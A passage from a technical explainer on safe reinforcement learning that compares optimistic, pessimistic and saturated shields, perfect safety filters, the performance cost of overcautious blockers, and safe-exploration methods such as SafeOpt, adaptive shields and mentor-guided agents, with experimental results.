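### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Any shield that tolerates some risk needs an assumption about what the agent would have done if chance events had turned out differently. Heck and colleagues define one shield that assumes the best and another that assumes the worst.

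The optimistic shield adds up the extra risk the agent has taken at each step compared with the safest choice, weighted by the probability of reaching that step. It vetoes a choice only if the total would exceed the allowance, which is the limit minus the risk of the safest policy. This shield never interferes with a policy that is within the limit, but it can permit unsafe ones. In the two-room example, each fatal action adds 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 to the total, which exactly uses up the allowance, so the shield permits both. An agent that takes the fatal action in whichever room it reaches therefore dies in every run, although the limit is one half.

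The pessimistic shield permits a risky choice only when the total risk would stay within the limit even if the agent behaved as dangerously as possible everywhere else. This guarantees that the risk never exceeds the limit. In the two rooms, however, the shield forbids both fatal actions, so the agent takes none of the risk that the limit allows.

A longer example from the same paper shows how the two shields respond to an agent's record. The agent passes through three stages. At each of the first two, it can take a safe path or one with a 10% risk. The third has an unavoidable 10% risk. The risk limit is 20%.

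- If the agent takes the safe path at stage one, the pessimistic shield lets it take the risky path at stage two, because its total risk can't exceed 19%.
- If the agent tosses a coin at stage one, the pessimistic shield vetoes the coin toss, because the total could reach 23% if the agent were reckless afterwards.
- The optimistic shield permits the coin toss, because the total would be only 14.5% if the agent were careful afterwards.

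### Saturated shields and how to build one

Some shields guarantee the limit but waste less of the allowance than the pessimistic one. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it can't permit any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the two-room example, one saturated shield permits the fatal action in the left room and forbids it in the right, and another does the reverse. Others divide the allowance, for instance by letting the agent take the fatal action with a probability of up to 30% in one room and 70% in the other. Someone has to choose among them, and the reward the agent loses depends on which room had the more valuable opportunity.

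Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but their proof doesn't provide a general method for finding one. Their program instead builds towards one step by step, starting with a shield that permits only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of choices that the agent has proposed, each recorded with the history that led to it, and adds them to the permitted list one at a time. After each addition, it calculates the highest total risk that any agent could reach under the new shield, and removes the choice if that risk exceeds the limit. The order matters because a useless choice added early can use up risk allowance that is needed to permit a valuable one later.

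The online version needs no log. The shield blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it. When the episode ends, the program tests whether the choice fits within the limit and, if so, permits it from the next episode onwards. The shield therefore becomes more permissive with experience while keeping every episode within the limit.

Heck and colleagues show that running this test immediately, instead of waiting for the next episode, destroys the guarantee. In the left room, the fatal action would fit within the limit because the list doesn't yet contain the fatal action on the right, so the program would permit it. If chance had sent the agent to the right room, the program would have permitted the fatal action there for the same reason, and the agent would die either way. The shield therefore has to divide the allowance between the rooms before chance picks one.

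The limit also applies to each episode separately, so catastrophes can still add up over many episodes.

### How much the shields permitted

One shield is more permissive than another if it permits every policy the other does and at least one more. Many pairs of shields can't be ranked this way, including the two saturated shields that favour different rooms. In their experiments, Heck and colleagues instead measured the share of an agent's proposed actions that each shield permitted over the first 50 steps.

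The experiments used four tasks: a slippery corridor with a pit, a device that must serve requests before its battery runs out, and two drone deliveries. The table shows the results for a greedy agent, which pursued reward and ignored safety. The offline shield was built from a log. The additive delta-shield limits the difference between an action's risk and the lowest available risk, rather than their ratio. The strictest limit was 5% in the corridor and 1% in the other three tasks.

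| Environment | Risk with no shield | Permitted by zero-risk shield | Permitted by offline shield, strictest limit | Permitted by offline shield, 20% limit | Permitted by additive delta-shield, 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 2% | 2% | 97% | 74% (risk 12.5%) |
| Battery device | 48% | 77% | 79% | 91% | 100% (risk 48%) |
| Small drone task | 24% | 21% | 22% | 66% | 100% (risk 24%) |
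| Large drone task | 91% | 16% | 16% | 74% | 92% (risk 14%) |

At a 20% limit, the offline shield permitted far more actions than the zero-risk shield in three of the four environments. The online shield permitted somewhat fewer, between 54% and 94% of actions. The pessimistic shield was almost the same as the zero-risk shield in every test. The optimistic shield permitted nearly every action, and in the large drone task it allowed a 59% risk.

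The additive delta-shield often either had no effect or was as strict as the zero-risk shield. In the large drone task, though, it permitted more actions than the offline shield and still kept the risk below 20%. A shield without a guarantee can therefore do better in a particular case, but the developer has to test it to find out.

The strictest limits matter most for catastrophes, since a developer worried about real ones would want a limit far below 1%. At the strictest limits, the offline shield permitted at most about two percentage points more of this agent's actions than the zero-risk shield did. The gain was larger for an agent that was already careful. In the small drone task, the zero-risk shield permitted 55% of the actions of a timid agent whose own risk was 1.4%, while the offline shield permitted 83% at a 1% limit.

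These percentages can be misleading, because one repeated veto can account for most of the blocked actions. In the corridor, the shield permitted 2% of the greedy agent's actions, or one in 50, so the agent may have kept proposing the same forbidden move. The same shield permitted 12% of a random agent's actions there.

### What the guarantee costs to compute

Once built, these shields are fast enough for simulations. On a single processor core, the zero-risk shield checked between 2,200 and 2,900 actions a second, and the online shield checked between 700 and 1,800. The online shield used less than 500 megabytes of extra memory. In most environments, the offline shield came close to its maximum permissiveness after 40,000 steps of data.

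Long tasks are harder for the shield because it tracks whole histories. When Heck and colleagues lengthened episodes in the small drone task from 10 steps to 200, the online shield slowed from 2,200 checks a second to 300. They also tried shields that consider only the current state. These worked slightly better than the history-tracking shields for the greedy agent on the battery device, because a choice permitted once was permitted every time the state recurred. In the small drone task, however, they permitted only 24% of actions, compared with 66% for the history-tracking shields.

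The largest of these environments had 87,000 states, which is small compared with real applications. Developers can handle larger ones by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety. For the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze, Jansen and colleagues ignored which dots the player had already eaten. This reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². The shield for their largest maze still took more than five hours to compute on one core, with a horizon of only ten steps. That horizon was too short for the shield to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding the player.

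Koenighofer and colleagues recommend using an upper bound on each action's risk when an exact calculation is too slow, and they suggest similar caution when the agent can't observe the full state. Both approximations preserve the guarantee but cause more false vetoes. The same is true of using a cautious model that the agent is still learning.

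## When a blocker lowers the performance an agent can finally reach

If a false veto blocks the best safe policy, the agent loses reward that further training cannot recover. To isolate this loss, suppose that the blocker never changes and never lets a catastrophe through, and that the agent can train indefinitely.

### The perfect filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen, Hu and Fisac, describes a blocker whose only permanent cost is the price of safety. The definition of this "perfect filter" starts from the largest possible safe set and counts an action as safe if it can't take the agent out of that set. A perfect filter meets two conditions:

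1. Whatever the agent proposes, the filter passes on a safe action.
2. If the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

A maximally permissive shield does the same when the tolerated risk is zero, but Oh and colleagues also cover continuous states, such as a robot's position and speed. Heck and colleagues' impossibility theorem rules out an equivalent when the tolerated risk is between 0 and 1.

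The theorem covers an agent that both trains and operates behind a perfect filter. Such an agent never leaves the safe set, even early in training. Any algorithm that provably converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges behind the filter, and the resulting policy performs as well as the best safe policy. More exactly, if a policy's return is within ε of the best in the filtered environment, then running it through the same filter gives a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

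### Why the theorem holds

The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. Without a filter, the value V of the best safe policy satisfies

V(s) = max over safe actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, E is an average over chance events, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards.

With the filter, the agent maximises over all actions, safe or not, but its reward and next state depend only on the action the filter passes on. That action is always safe, and the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. The agent therefore has the same outcomes to choose from as an agent restricted to safe actions, so the two equations are identical. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the best achievable values are equal.

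The argument doesn't require the agent to learn what is dangerous. A driving agent could floor the accelerator beside every wall, because the filter always turns this into a safe speed. This does no harm while the filter is running, but the same policy could be catastrophic without it. An engineer can also build the filter into the agent's policy instead of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proves that under mild assumptions the best achievable value is the same either way.

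Oh and colleagues present their result as correcting the belief that enforcing safety must limit performance. This slightly overstates the result, because the theorem compares the agent only with the best *safe* policy. The warehouse robot from the earlier example would still be blocked from the route worth 12 and would end up with a reward of 10. The theorem also doesn't estimate how long training takes.

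### What the theorem assumes

The main assumption is that a perfect filter exists and the developer has it. According to Oh and colleagues, the exact calculation becomes impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions. Their test tasks had 40 and 72 dimensions, so they had to approximate.

Training must also start inside the safe set. Outside it, no policy can guarantee avoiding failure, and the filter has no safe action to pass on. A robot that someone has just pushed hard towards a bystander may be in this position. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a filter for such cases that looks for the action with the least predicted harm. In their simulations, a humanoid robot that had been pushed hard let itself fall away from the area it was supposed to protect.

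Finally, the environment and the filter must stay the same. If the floor becomes slippery after the developer has built the filter, the filter starts to miss catastrophes. If the robot gets better brakes, the filter keeps forbidding actions that have become safe.

This assumption also fails when the opponent is learning too. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proves a version for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. When both players have perfect filters and commit to safe actions, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on in the filtered game is also one that neither can improve on in the original game restricted to safe play. The paper leaves open how much of this result holds when the filters are imperfect.

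### When the filter's safe set is too small

If a filter permits only some of the safe actions, the maximum in the equation is taken over fewer actions. The agent then learns the best policy that the filter permits, which may be worse than the best safe policy.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a filter that relies on a backup controller. The filter keeps the robot in states from which the backup controller could bring it to a small region known to be safe, within a fixed time and without an accident on the way. A clumsy backup controller can recover from few states, so the filter forbids many actions that a more skilful one would have made safe. The result is

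best return the filter permits ≤ best safe return,

and the two are equal if the filter permits a best safe policy. The difference is the price of overcaution. Yun and colleagues enlarge the permitted set by training the backup controller to recover quickly. Allowing more time for recovery also enlarges it, but adds constraints to check at every step.

Lack of data can also make the permitted set too small. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) give the example of an action whose risk is known only to lie between 10% and 30%, when the limit is 20%. A shield based on the worst case forbids the action. If the real risk is 12%, more data would eventually correct the mistake, so they recompute the shield as the agent gathers experience. If the developer froze the shield early, the agent could never use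 the action, however long it trained.

Measuring how much return overcaution loses requires knowing the best return a safe policy can achieve, which is rarely possible. Zhang and colleagues used a problem simple enough to calculate it. An object moves along a line with limited acceleration and must stay within one unit of the centre. The reward rises as the object approaches points two units from the centre, which are out of bounds, so the best safe policy is to get to the boundary quickly and stay there.

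Agents were trained through several filters. The crudest kind caps the speed of approach to the boundary at a fixed multiple of the remaining distance, and ignores the limit on acceleration.

| Filter during training and use | Average return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| None needed (best safe controller, calculated exactly) | −219.37 | 100% |
| Exact filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| Learned filter | −220.64 | 100% |
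| Speed limit of 0.5 × distance | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Speed limit of 3 × distance | −187.46 | 0% |

The exact filter lowered the return by almost nothing, as the theorem predicts. The stricter speed limit lowered it by 22 points, or about 10%. Training runs with the stricter limit all ended at nearly the same return, so the loss looks like a ceiling on performance rather than unfinished learning. The agent still wasn't perfectly safe under the stricter limit, because the filter used the wrong model of the object's motion.

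In the last row, an agent that broke the rule in every run earned about 32 points more than the best safe controller, so requiring safety lowers the highest achievable score by at least that much.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated environments. In both, a small two-wheeled car must stay inside a square wall. In the Goal task it drives to a fixed target while avoiding four pillars, and in the Circle task it earns reward for driving fast along a circle. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

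Both filters use a learned fallback policy that tries to keep the car safe. The value-based filter relies on a neural network's estimate of whether the car is still safe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action if the car nearly stops without an accident. A stationary car is safe in these tasks, so the rollout-based filter comes with a safety guarantee.

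The paper compared the filtered agents with two others. One used the same learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), without a filter, and its episodes ended at the first violation. The other used constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations but doesn't block actions.

| | Goal task | Circle task |
|---|---|---|
| Violations with rollout-based filter | None | None |
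| Violations with value-based filter | Some, but fewer than SAC or CPO | Some, but fewer than SAC or CPO |
| Final return | Filtered agents at least matched SAC; CPO caught up only with much longer training | Rollout-based filter clearly best; value-based filter similar to SAC; CPO similar after much longer training |
| Speed of learning | Filtered agents about as fast as SAC; CPO much slower | Rollout-based filter fastest; CPO much slower |

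The rollout-based filter probably sped up learning in the Circle task because an agent that tries to go fast keeps hitting the wall, and the filter removes those wasted attempts. In the Goal task, the shortest path often misses the obstacles, so the filter had fewer wasted attempts to remove.

These results show that an approximate filter can be good enough for an agent to match unfiltered training. The filters may still have lowered performance, because nobody calculated the best return a safe agent could get in either task. In the Circle task, the agent with the value-based filter matched SAC, but the agent with the rollout-based filter did clearly better than both while staying safe. If Oh and colleagues had tested only the value-based filter, it would have seemed to have no effect on final performance.

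The tasks also leave room for some overcaution. The circle lies inside the wall, so a filter that keeps the car slightly too far from the wall may never interfere with the best route. The task with the object on the line is a much harder test because the object's best position is exactly at the boundary.

The most useful missing experiment would measure the final return at each setting as a filter becomes steadily more conservative. Oh and colleagues came close by trying a range of thresholds for the value-based filter, but they report results only for the threshold with the highest return and fewest violations, which was 0.4 for Goal and 0.1 for Circle.

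### What a stricter filter costs

Zhang and colleagues tested the speed-limit filter at four strengths on a simulated humanoid that walks at a commanded speed near areas it must not enter. They ran 4,096 walks at each strength.

| Filter | Safe walks | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Speed limit of 5 × distance | 94.80% | 2,373 |
| Speed limit of 1 × distance | 99.71% | 2,362 |
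| Speed limit of 0.1 × distance | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| No movement towards the area | 99.95% | 2,094 |
| Learned filter | 99.95% | 2,365 |

Adding a filter with a limit of 1 × distance prevented nearly all the violations and lowered the return by less than 3%. Tightening the limit to 0.1 prevented about ten more violations in 4,096 walks and lowered the return by another 180 points. The strictest setting lowered it by a further 88 points and prevented no more violations. The learned filter was as safe as the two strictest settings and kept 97% of the unfiltered return, so most of the return lost under those settings was due to overcaution.

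This comparison probably exaggerates the permanent loss, because the agent with the learned filter had trained with it, whereas the speed limits were applied to a walking policy that had trained without them. The theorem covers only agents that train through their filter. In a Circle task like the one above, Zhang and colleagues found that the average return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 when the filter was added only after training.

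Wu and colleagues found the same in a game where one four-legged robot tries to get past another. They added a learned filter to an agent that had trained without one, in episodes that ended at any violation. Its win rate dropped from 68% to 46%, while its share of safe games stayed at about 69%. An agent that had trained with the filter won 77.5% of its games and was safe in 88%. A developer who adds a blocker to a finished agent may therefore see a large drop in performance that retraining with the blocker could remove.

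### When the unsafe gamble pays

An older experiment shows a shield lowering an agent's reward even though the agent trained with it. In the Refuel task from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022), a rover crosses a small grid while avoiding an obstacle. Every move uses energy, and the rover can recharge only at certain stations. Its only reward is 10 points for arriving. A collision or an empty battery ends the episode. The rover's movements are uncertain, and so are its readings of its position and battery.

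The shield permits an action only if the rover will still have a sure way to reach the goal eventually and avoid both accidents. It makes the rover turn back and recharge just before it might stray too far from a station, so the rover may need several attempts to get across. In very short episodes, the shielded rover never reached the goal, while an unshielded rover risked running out of fuel and often arrived in under 13 steps. The gap faded as episodes got longer because the shielded rover had more chances of a lucky run.

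The shield itself doesn't seem to have been too strict. It was computed with a method from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020). For a Refuel grid of this size, that method took 6 seconds and found the same safe region as a slower method guaranteed to find the largest one, so no shield with the same sensors and the same definition of safety could have permitted more.

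But that definition is stricter than a short episode requires. Near the end of an episode, a rover with a full battery could head for the goal, miss it, and still have charge when time runs out. The shield may forbid this because the rover could be stranded later. If nothing after the episode matters, the performance lost this way is due to overcaution. Some of the loss may also come from a failure to learn, since a rover that never reaches the goal never receives a reward to learn from.

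For a real rover that has to keep working afterwards, most of the loss probably comes from the safety requirement. How many points that requirement loses depends heavily on the deadline. With unlimited time, the best safe policy is certain to arrive and earns all 10 points, the most any policy can earn, so requiring safety doesn't lower the score.

The gamble is also worthwhile only because the reward doesn't include the value of the rover. Suppose the gamble succeeds 60% of the time, for an average of 6 points. If losing the rover subtracted more than 15 points, gambling would be worse than standing still, and the shield would raise the rover's score instead of lowering it.

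Carr and colleagues suggest gradually removing the shield once the agent has learned from it, if violations are tolerable. Across six tasks, agents whose shields were removed this way averaged 27 violations during training and 5 afterwards, compared with 3,153 and 1,023 for agents that never had a shield. Removing the shield lifts its limit on performance but also ends its guarantee against violations, so the method doesn't suit a catastrophe that must never happen.

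## What vetoes do to exploration

The filters in the last section relied on a model of the environment or a good estimate of which states were safe. In an unfamiliar environment, the blocker has to learn what is dangerous while the agent learns the task, and both learn from the actions the blocker permits.

A blocker that assumes the worst will veto an action nobody has tried, because the action's risk could lie anywhere in a wide range. The veto then stops the agent from collecting data about the action, so the range stays wide and the veto stays in place, even if the action is harmless. Brorholt and colleagues ran into this problem with their adaptive shields, which couldn't distinguish actions known to be risky from actions with too little data to judge.

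A few trials can't show that an action is safe enough to allow. To show with 95% confidence that its risk of catastrophe is below 1%, the agent would have to take the action about 300 times without a catastrophe. For a risk below one in a million, it would need about three million trials. The blocker therefore needs evidence from sources other than trials. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of learning about tigers by buying a book rather than a tiger.

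### Extending a safe region from its edge

One source of evidence is similar cases that the agent has already tried. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, uses this idea to tune a system's settings. The developer supplies at least one setting known to be safe and a limit on how quickly safety can change between similar settings. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

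1. Test a setting, measure its safety margin and compute a confidence interval for the true margin.
2. Add a new setting to the safe set if its margin can't be negative, given the lower end of a nearby interval and the limit on change.
3. Choose the next test from within the safe set, either because the setting might be the best one or because the result might enlarge the set.

Matteo Turchetta and colleagues adapted the method in 2016 for an agent that moves around, such as a Mars rover. The agent must also be able to reach each new state by a safe path and get back.

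The grid below shows how this can fail. Each number is a cell's true safety margin, and a negative margin means catastrophe. The developer knows that the margin changes by at most 1 between neighbouring cells. If the agent visits a cell with a margin of 2, every cell within two steps must therefore be safe. A margin below 1 doesn't establish that any other cell is safe. For simplicity, the agent measures margins exactly. The blocker eventually permits the cells in bold.

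| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | **2** | **1.5** (reward 4) | **0.8** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Middle | **2** (start) | **2** | **1** | **0.4** | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2 (reward 10) |
| Bottom | **1.5** | **1** | **0.2** | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The agent could safely walk along the middle row to the reward of 10, but it never gets past column 4. The margin there is 0.4, so the next cell's margin could be as low as −0.6, and the blocker vetoes the move. Measuring column 4 again doesn't help, because its margin really is 0.4. The agent settles for the reward of 4, and nine safe cells remain unexplored. SafeOpt's guarantee still holds, because it covers only the best option in the region that the algorithm can confirm is safe.

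The result also depends on the assumed limit on change. If the developer cautiously set it at 2 per step, the blocker would permit only seven cells instead of ten. At 0.5, the agent could reach the reward of 10, but the blocker would also permit both deadly cells in the bottom row.

Methods based on SafeOpt have worked on real machines, but they can handle only a few parameters, according to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026). Methods for larger problems usually replace the known limit on change with a learned estimate of risk.

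### Deliberately overestimating danger

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues trained a neural network called a safety critic to estimate the chance that an action leads to a catastrophic failure. The critic learns only from a signal that a failure has just happened, so it can't learn anything until the agent has failed a few times.

The researchers designed the critic to overestimate danger. Besides fitting the critic to the recorded failures, training raises its estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. These adjustments largely cancel out for familiar actions, so the inflated estimates are mainly for unfamiliar ones.

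If the critic's estimate of an action's danger exceeds the threshold, the agent draws another action from its policy, up to 100 times. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate, so it can keep collecting data. Without this last rule, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge, a critic that overestimated danger too strongly would stop the agent altogether. But with it, the agent sometimes takes actions that the critic has rejected, especially early in training, when the critic is least accurate.

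They tested the method on five simulated tasks: two mazes with traps, two in which a robot arm pushes a block, and one in which a four-legged robot must walk without falling. The method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods. Its agents earned rewards similar to or higher than those of every alternative, including an agent with no safety limit.

The failure limit in that comparison was about 3% of episodes, which is far too high for a real catastrophe. Stricter limits reduced failures further but slowed learning. Even with a limit of zero, the agents failed quite often for about the first 500 episodes of training. In one of the mazes, giving the critic 1,000 labelled examples of safe and unsafe positions beforehand greatly reduced failures, so a little advance information can replace some dangerous trials.

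### Shields that adapt as data arrives

Brorholt and colleagues tested the effect on exploration more directly. Their program starts with the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. Every 1,000 episodes, it updates its range for each probability and the shield based on those ranges. They compared this adaptive shield with one computed from the true probabilities in five small simulated environments, with 100 runs per setting. Both shields were meant to keep the risk over the next 100 steps below 5%.

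In one environment, an ant has to get round a predator to reach a goal, and it is more likely to slip towards the predator the closer it gets to it. The ant explored widely around its route when the shield used the true probabilities. It reached the goal but kept to a few narrow paths under the adaptive shields that used a range for each probability. It almost never left the area around the start under a version that used a single best guess for each probability.

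Another environment rewards the agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. With the true probabilities, the shielded agent earned 19.86 on average, and 4.5% of its episodes were unsafe. With the adaptive shield it earned 8.27, and about 4% were unsafe. More than half of the reward was therefore lost with almost no gain in safety. (An agent with no shield earned 30.35, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe.)

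Caution about the unknown can even make the agent less safe. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the agent soon found a mediocre route and gathered a lot of data on it. Other routes then looked riskier only because their ranges of estimated risk were wider, so the shield kept the agent on the first route even though a safer one may have existed. The final policy was unsafe in about 8% of episodes. More optimistic shields, which judge an action by the low end of its range, let the agent explore more routes.

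To keep collecting data, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of training steps and take a completely random action. When they restricted these random actions to permitted ones, the agent eventually stopped exploring after the shield had found one acceptable route. This made little difference where the first route was good enough, but in the ant and gravity tasks the agent missed better ones. Unshielded exploration is a poor solution where catastrophes are real, though, because at that rate the agent would almost certainly take at least one unshielded action over 100 steps, and would take five on average.

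The interval between updates also mattered. The table shows the final policy's average reward, with the share of unsafe episodes in brackets.

| Episodes between updates | Ant | Sinkholes | Gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74 (9.7%) | 78.71 (5.4%) | −2.32 (0.0%) |
| 500 | −10.46 (11.0%) | 84.78 (4.1%) | 2.95 (1.9%) |
| 1,000 | 5.27 (4.5%) | 57.05 (3.6%) | 8.27 (3.9%) |
| 2,000 | 6.06 (4.0%) | 57.93 (3.6%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

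In the ant and gravity tasks, updating the shield frequently lowered the reward considerably, even though the shield then used more recent data. A likely reason is that the first shield, which has no data, rates every action as too risky and falls back on permitting any action almost as safe as the safest. Its risk estimates barely differ between actions, so this rule probably leaves the agent fairly free. An early update replaces that loose shield with a stricter one based on very little experience. Frequent updates helped in the sinkholes task, in which the agent crosses a field of holes to reach one of several goals, so no single update interval is best for every task.

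In the same experiments, extending the shield's horizon from 100 steps to 200 made it stricter, but the effect on reward varied between tasks. In the gravity task, the longer horizon reduced unsafe episodes from 4.0% to 1.5% but lowered the reward by 85%. In the ant and sinkholes tasks, it hardly changed the reward. The gravity task's later checkpoints are riskier to visit, so a stricter shield there blocks much of the behavior that earns the agent its reward.

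### Keeping a safe policy in reserve

Wendl and colleagues give the agent a safe but poorly performing backup policy, which a developer might train in a simulator or from old data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent try new actions as long as the backup policy could still take over in time.

Safety here means keeping the expected total of some cost, such as damage, within a budget. Before each action, the algorithm adds up three amounts: the cost so far, the predicted cost of taking the action and then switching to the backup policy, and a penalty for uncertainty in the prediction. If the total reaches the budget, the backup policy acts instead. For example, with a budget of 10, a cost so far of 3, a predicted further cost of 4 and an uncertainty penalty of 5, the total is 12 and the backup policy takes over. If more data later reduces the penalty to 2, the total is 9 and the agent may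 take the action.

The agent can practise risky behaviour in a simulation based on a learned model, where it receives a bonus for seeking out situations where the model is uncertain. A simulated run ends when the backup policy would take over in reality, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would have earned. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the backup policy whenever it can safely do better.

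Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the budget in every episode and eventually reaches the best policy the budget allows. In their experiments, including one on a real robot, SOOPER was safer and performed better than earlier methods.

The proof avoids the dead end in the grid example only under strong assumptions. The environment must change smoothly, at a rate the developer can bound, and the model's uncertainty estimates must be reliable. The backup policy must also incur no more cost than the best policy from every state, so in the grid, the developer would already need a controller that can take over safely in the narrow gap.

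The budget must also be above zero. The total can't be negative, so with a budget of zero no action could pass the test, and the agent would always follow the backup policy. The method suits damage that is tolerable in small amounts better than a catastrophe that must never happen.

### When vetoes speed up learning

Vetoes can also help an agent explore by sparing it useless trials. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play a two-player version of the video game Snake. Each snake tries to eat all its own apples first or make the other crash. At each junction, a shield calculated the risk of a collision over the next 15 moves and blocked the more dangerous turns.

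With the shield, a simple learning agent earned high rewards from the start of training because it never lost a game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still in place, while an agent that never had one won 54. The shield was also preventing crashes during the test, so the higher score doesn't prove that the shielded agent learned more.

A second experiment separates the two effects. The researchers trained four more advanced agents for 270,000 steps each, one without a shield and three with different versions, then had each agent play 1,000 games with the same shield. The agent trained without a shield won 913 games, and the others won between 906 and 925. Shielding had improved results during training but made almost no difference to how well the agents eventually played behind a shield. When the researchers removed the shield, the agents trained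 with one won fewer games than the agent trained without one.

The shield did well partly because Könighofer and colleagues had an accurate model of the game. Most of its vetoes blocked moves that were likely to end in a crash, which would have ended the game and kept the agent from learning anything more from it. Brorholt and colleagues' adaptive shields also had to veto moves about which little was known, and an agent learns most from such moves.

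In a version of Snake that rewarded eating apples, the agent did slightly worse during training with a shield that blocked any move with more than a 1% risk of collision than with one that allowed up to 50%. The stricter shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight danger, which gave the opponent time to finish first.

### Why an agent can't try everything

Any cautious method may leave good options undiscovered. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent determined to miss nothing faces the worse outcome of being killed or incapacitated. Their agent has one life and no resets, and is guaranteed to become optimal in the long run in any environment whose behavior a computer could calculate.

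"Optimal" here means doing as well as possible from the agent's current position, so an agent stuck in a trap can still be optimal if it does the best it can there. To meet even this weak standard, an agent must explore so much that, with probability 1, it eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that can no longer harm itself has usually lost much of its power to act.

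The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the agent stops trying some action after n attempts. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has observed, but gives the maximum reward for ever after attempt n + 1. An agent that never makes that attempt isn't optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore keep trying every action, and every sequence of actions that a program could specify, for as long as the opportunity recurs. If one of those sequences has a small fixed chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the agent's chance of survival falls towards zero.

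The theorem assumes that the real environment never offers permanent near-maximal reward, since an agent that found it could stop exploring. The theorem also gives no timescale, so the agent might survive for a very long time.

The guarantee is the most demanding part, because the agent has to take every far-fetched possibility seriously. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out. An agent that weighs possibilities by their probability can leave such questions open. In one of the researchers' examples, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or possibly 0 forever. Trying the second action at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. If it still gives 0 at step 100, trying it again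 has an expected value below 0.46, so the agent should stop trying it.

The theorem means that any blocker in an unknown environment will make the agent miss some opportunities, because no blocker can keep the agent safe and also let it check every possibility. Some vetoes will be false, even though nobody could have known this at the time.

### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that never explores on its own. It is more likely to let a mentor choose the next actions when it expects to learn a lot from exploring. When the mentor isn't choosing, it takes the action it currently estimates is best. They prove that the share of decisions it hands over falls to zero and that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. The proof assumes that the agent's initial hypotheses include both the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that the agent gives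 little weight to the distant future.

Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over about 7% of its moves to the mentor. It did better than the mentor and better than three agents with the long-run guarantee, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. But Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and it could still cause a catastrophe when acting on its own mistaken beliefs.

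Cohen and colleagues also compare mentors with human blockers like those in the 2017 Atari experiment. They consider blocking better when a person can reliably recognise dangerous actions as they arise, because it interferes less with the agent. But a blocker may fail to recognise the danger in a complicated plan that an agent proposes. The same person would be safe as a mentor if they would never think of the plan themselves.

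Plaut and colleagues reach a similar solution in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, but without requiring the agent to assign probabilities to every possible environment, which is impractical in complex settings. They first show that a mentor alone isn't enough, because in the worst case an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

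The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent can't learn anything about one section from advice about another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent has asked about 1,000 of them. It has to guess in the rest, and half its guesses are wrong. A wrong action has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but over a million steps the agent's chance of avoiding one is about 1 in 80,000.

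The agent can escape this result under three conditions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy. For the guarantee to be useful, that policy should almost always be safe.
- Advice carries over between similar situations. If two situations are a distance d apart, using the mentor's action from one in the other adds at most L × d to the risk, for some constant L.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough for an ordinary algorithm to learn if no mistake were fatal.

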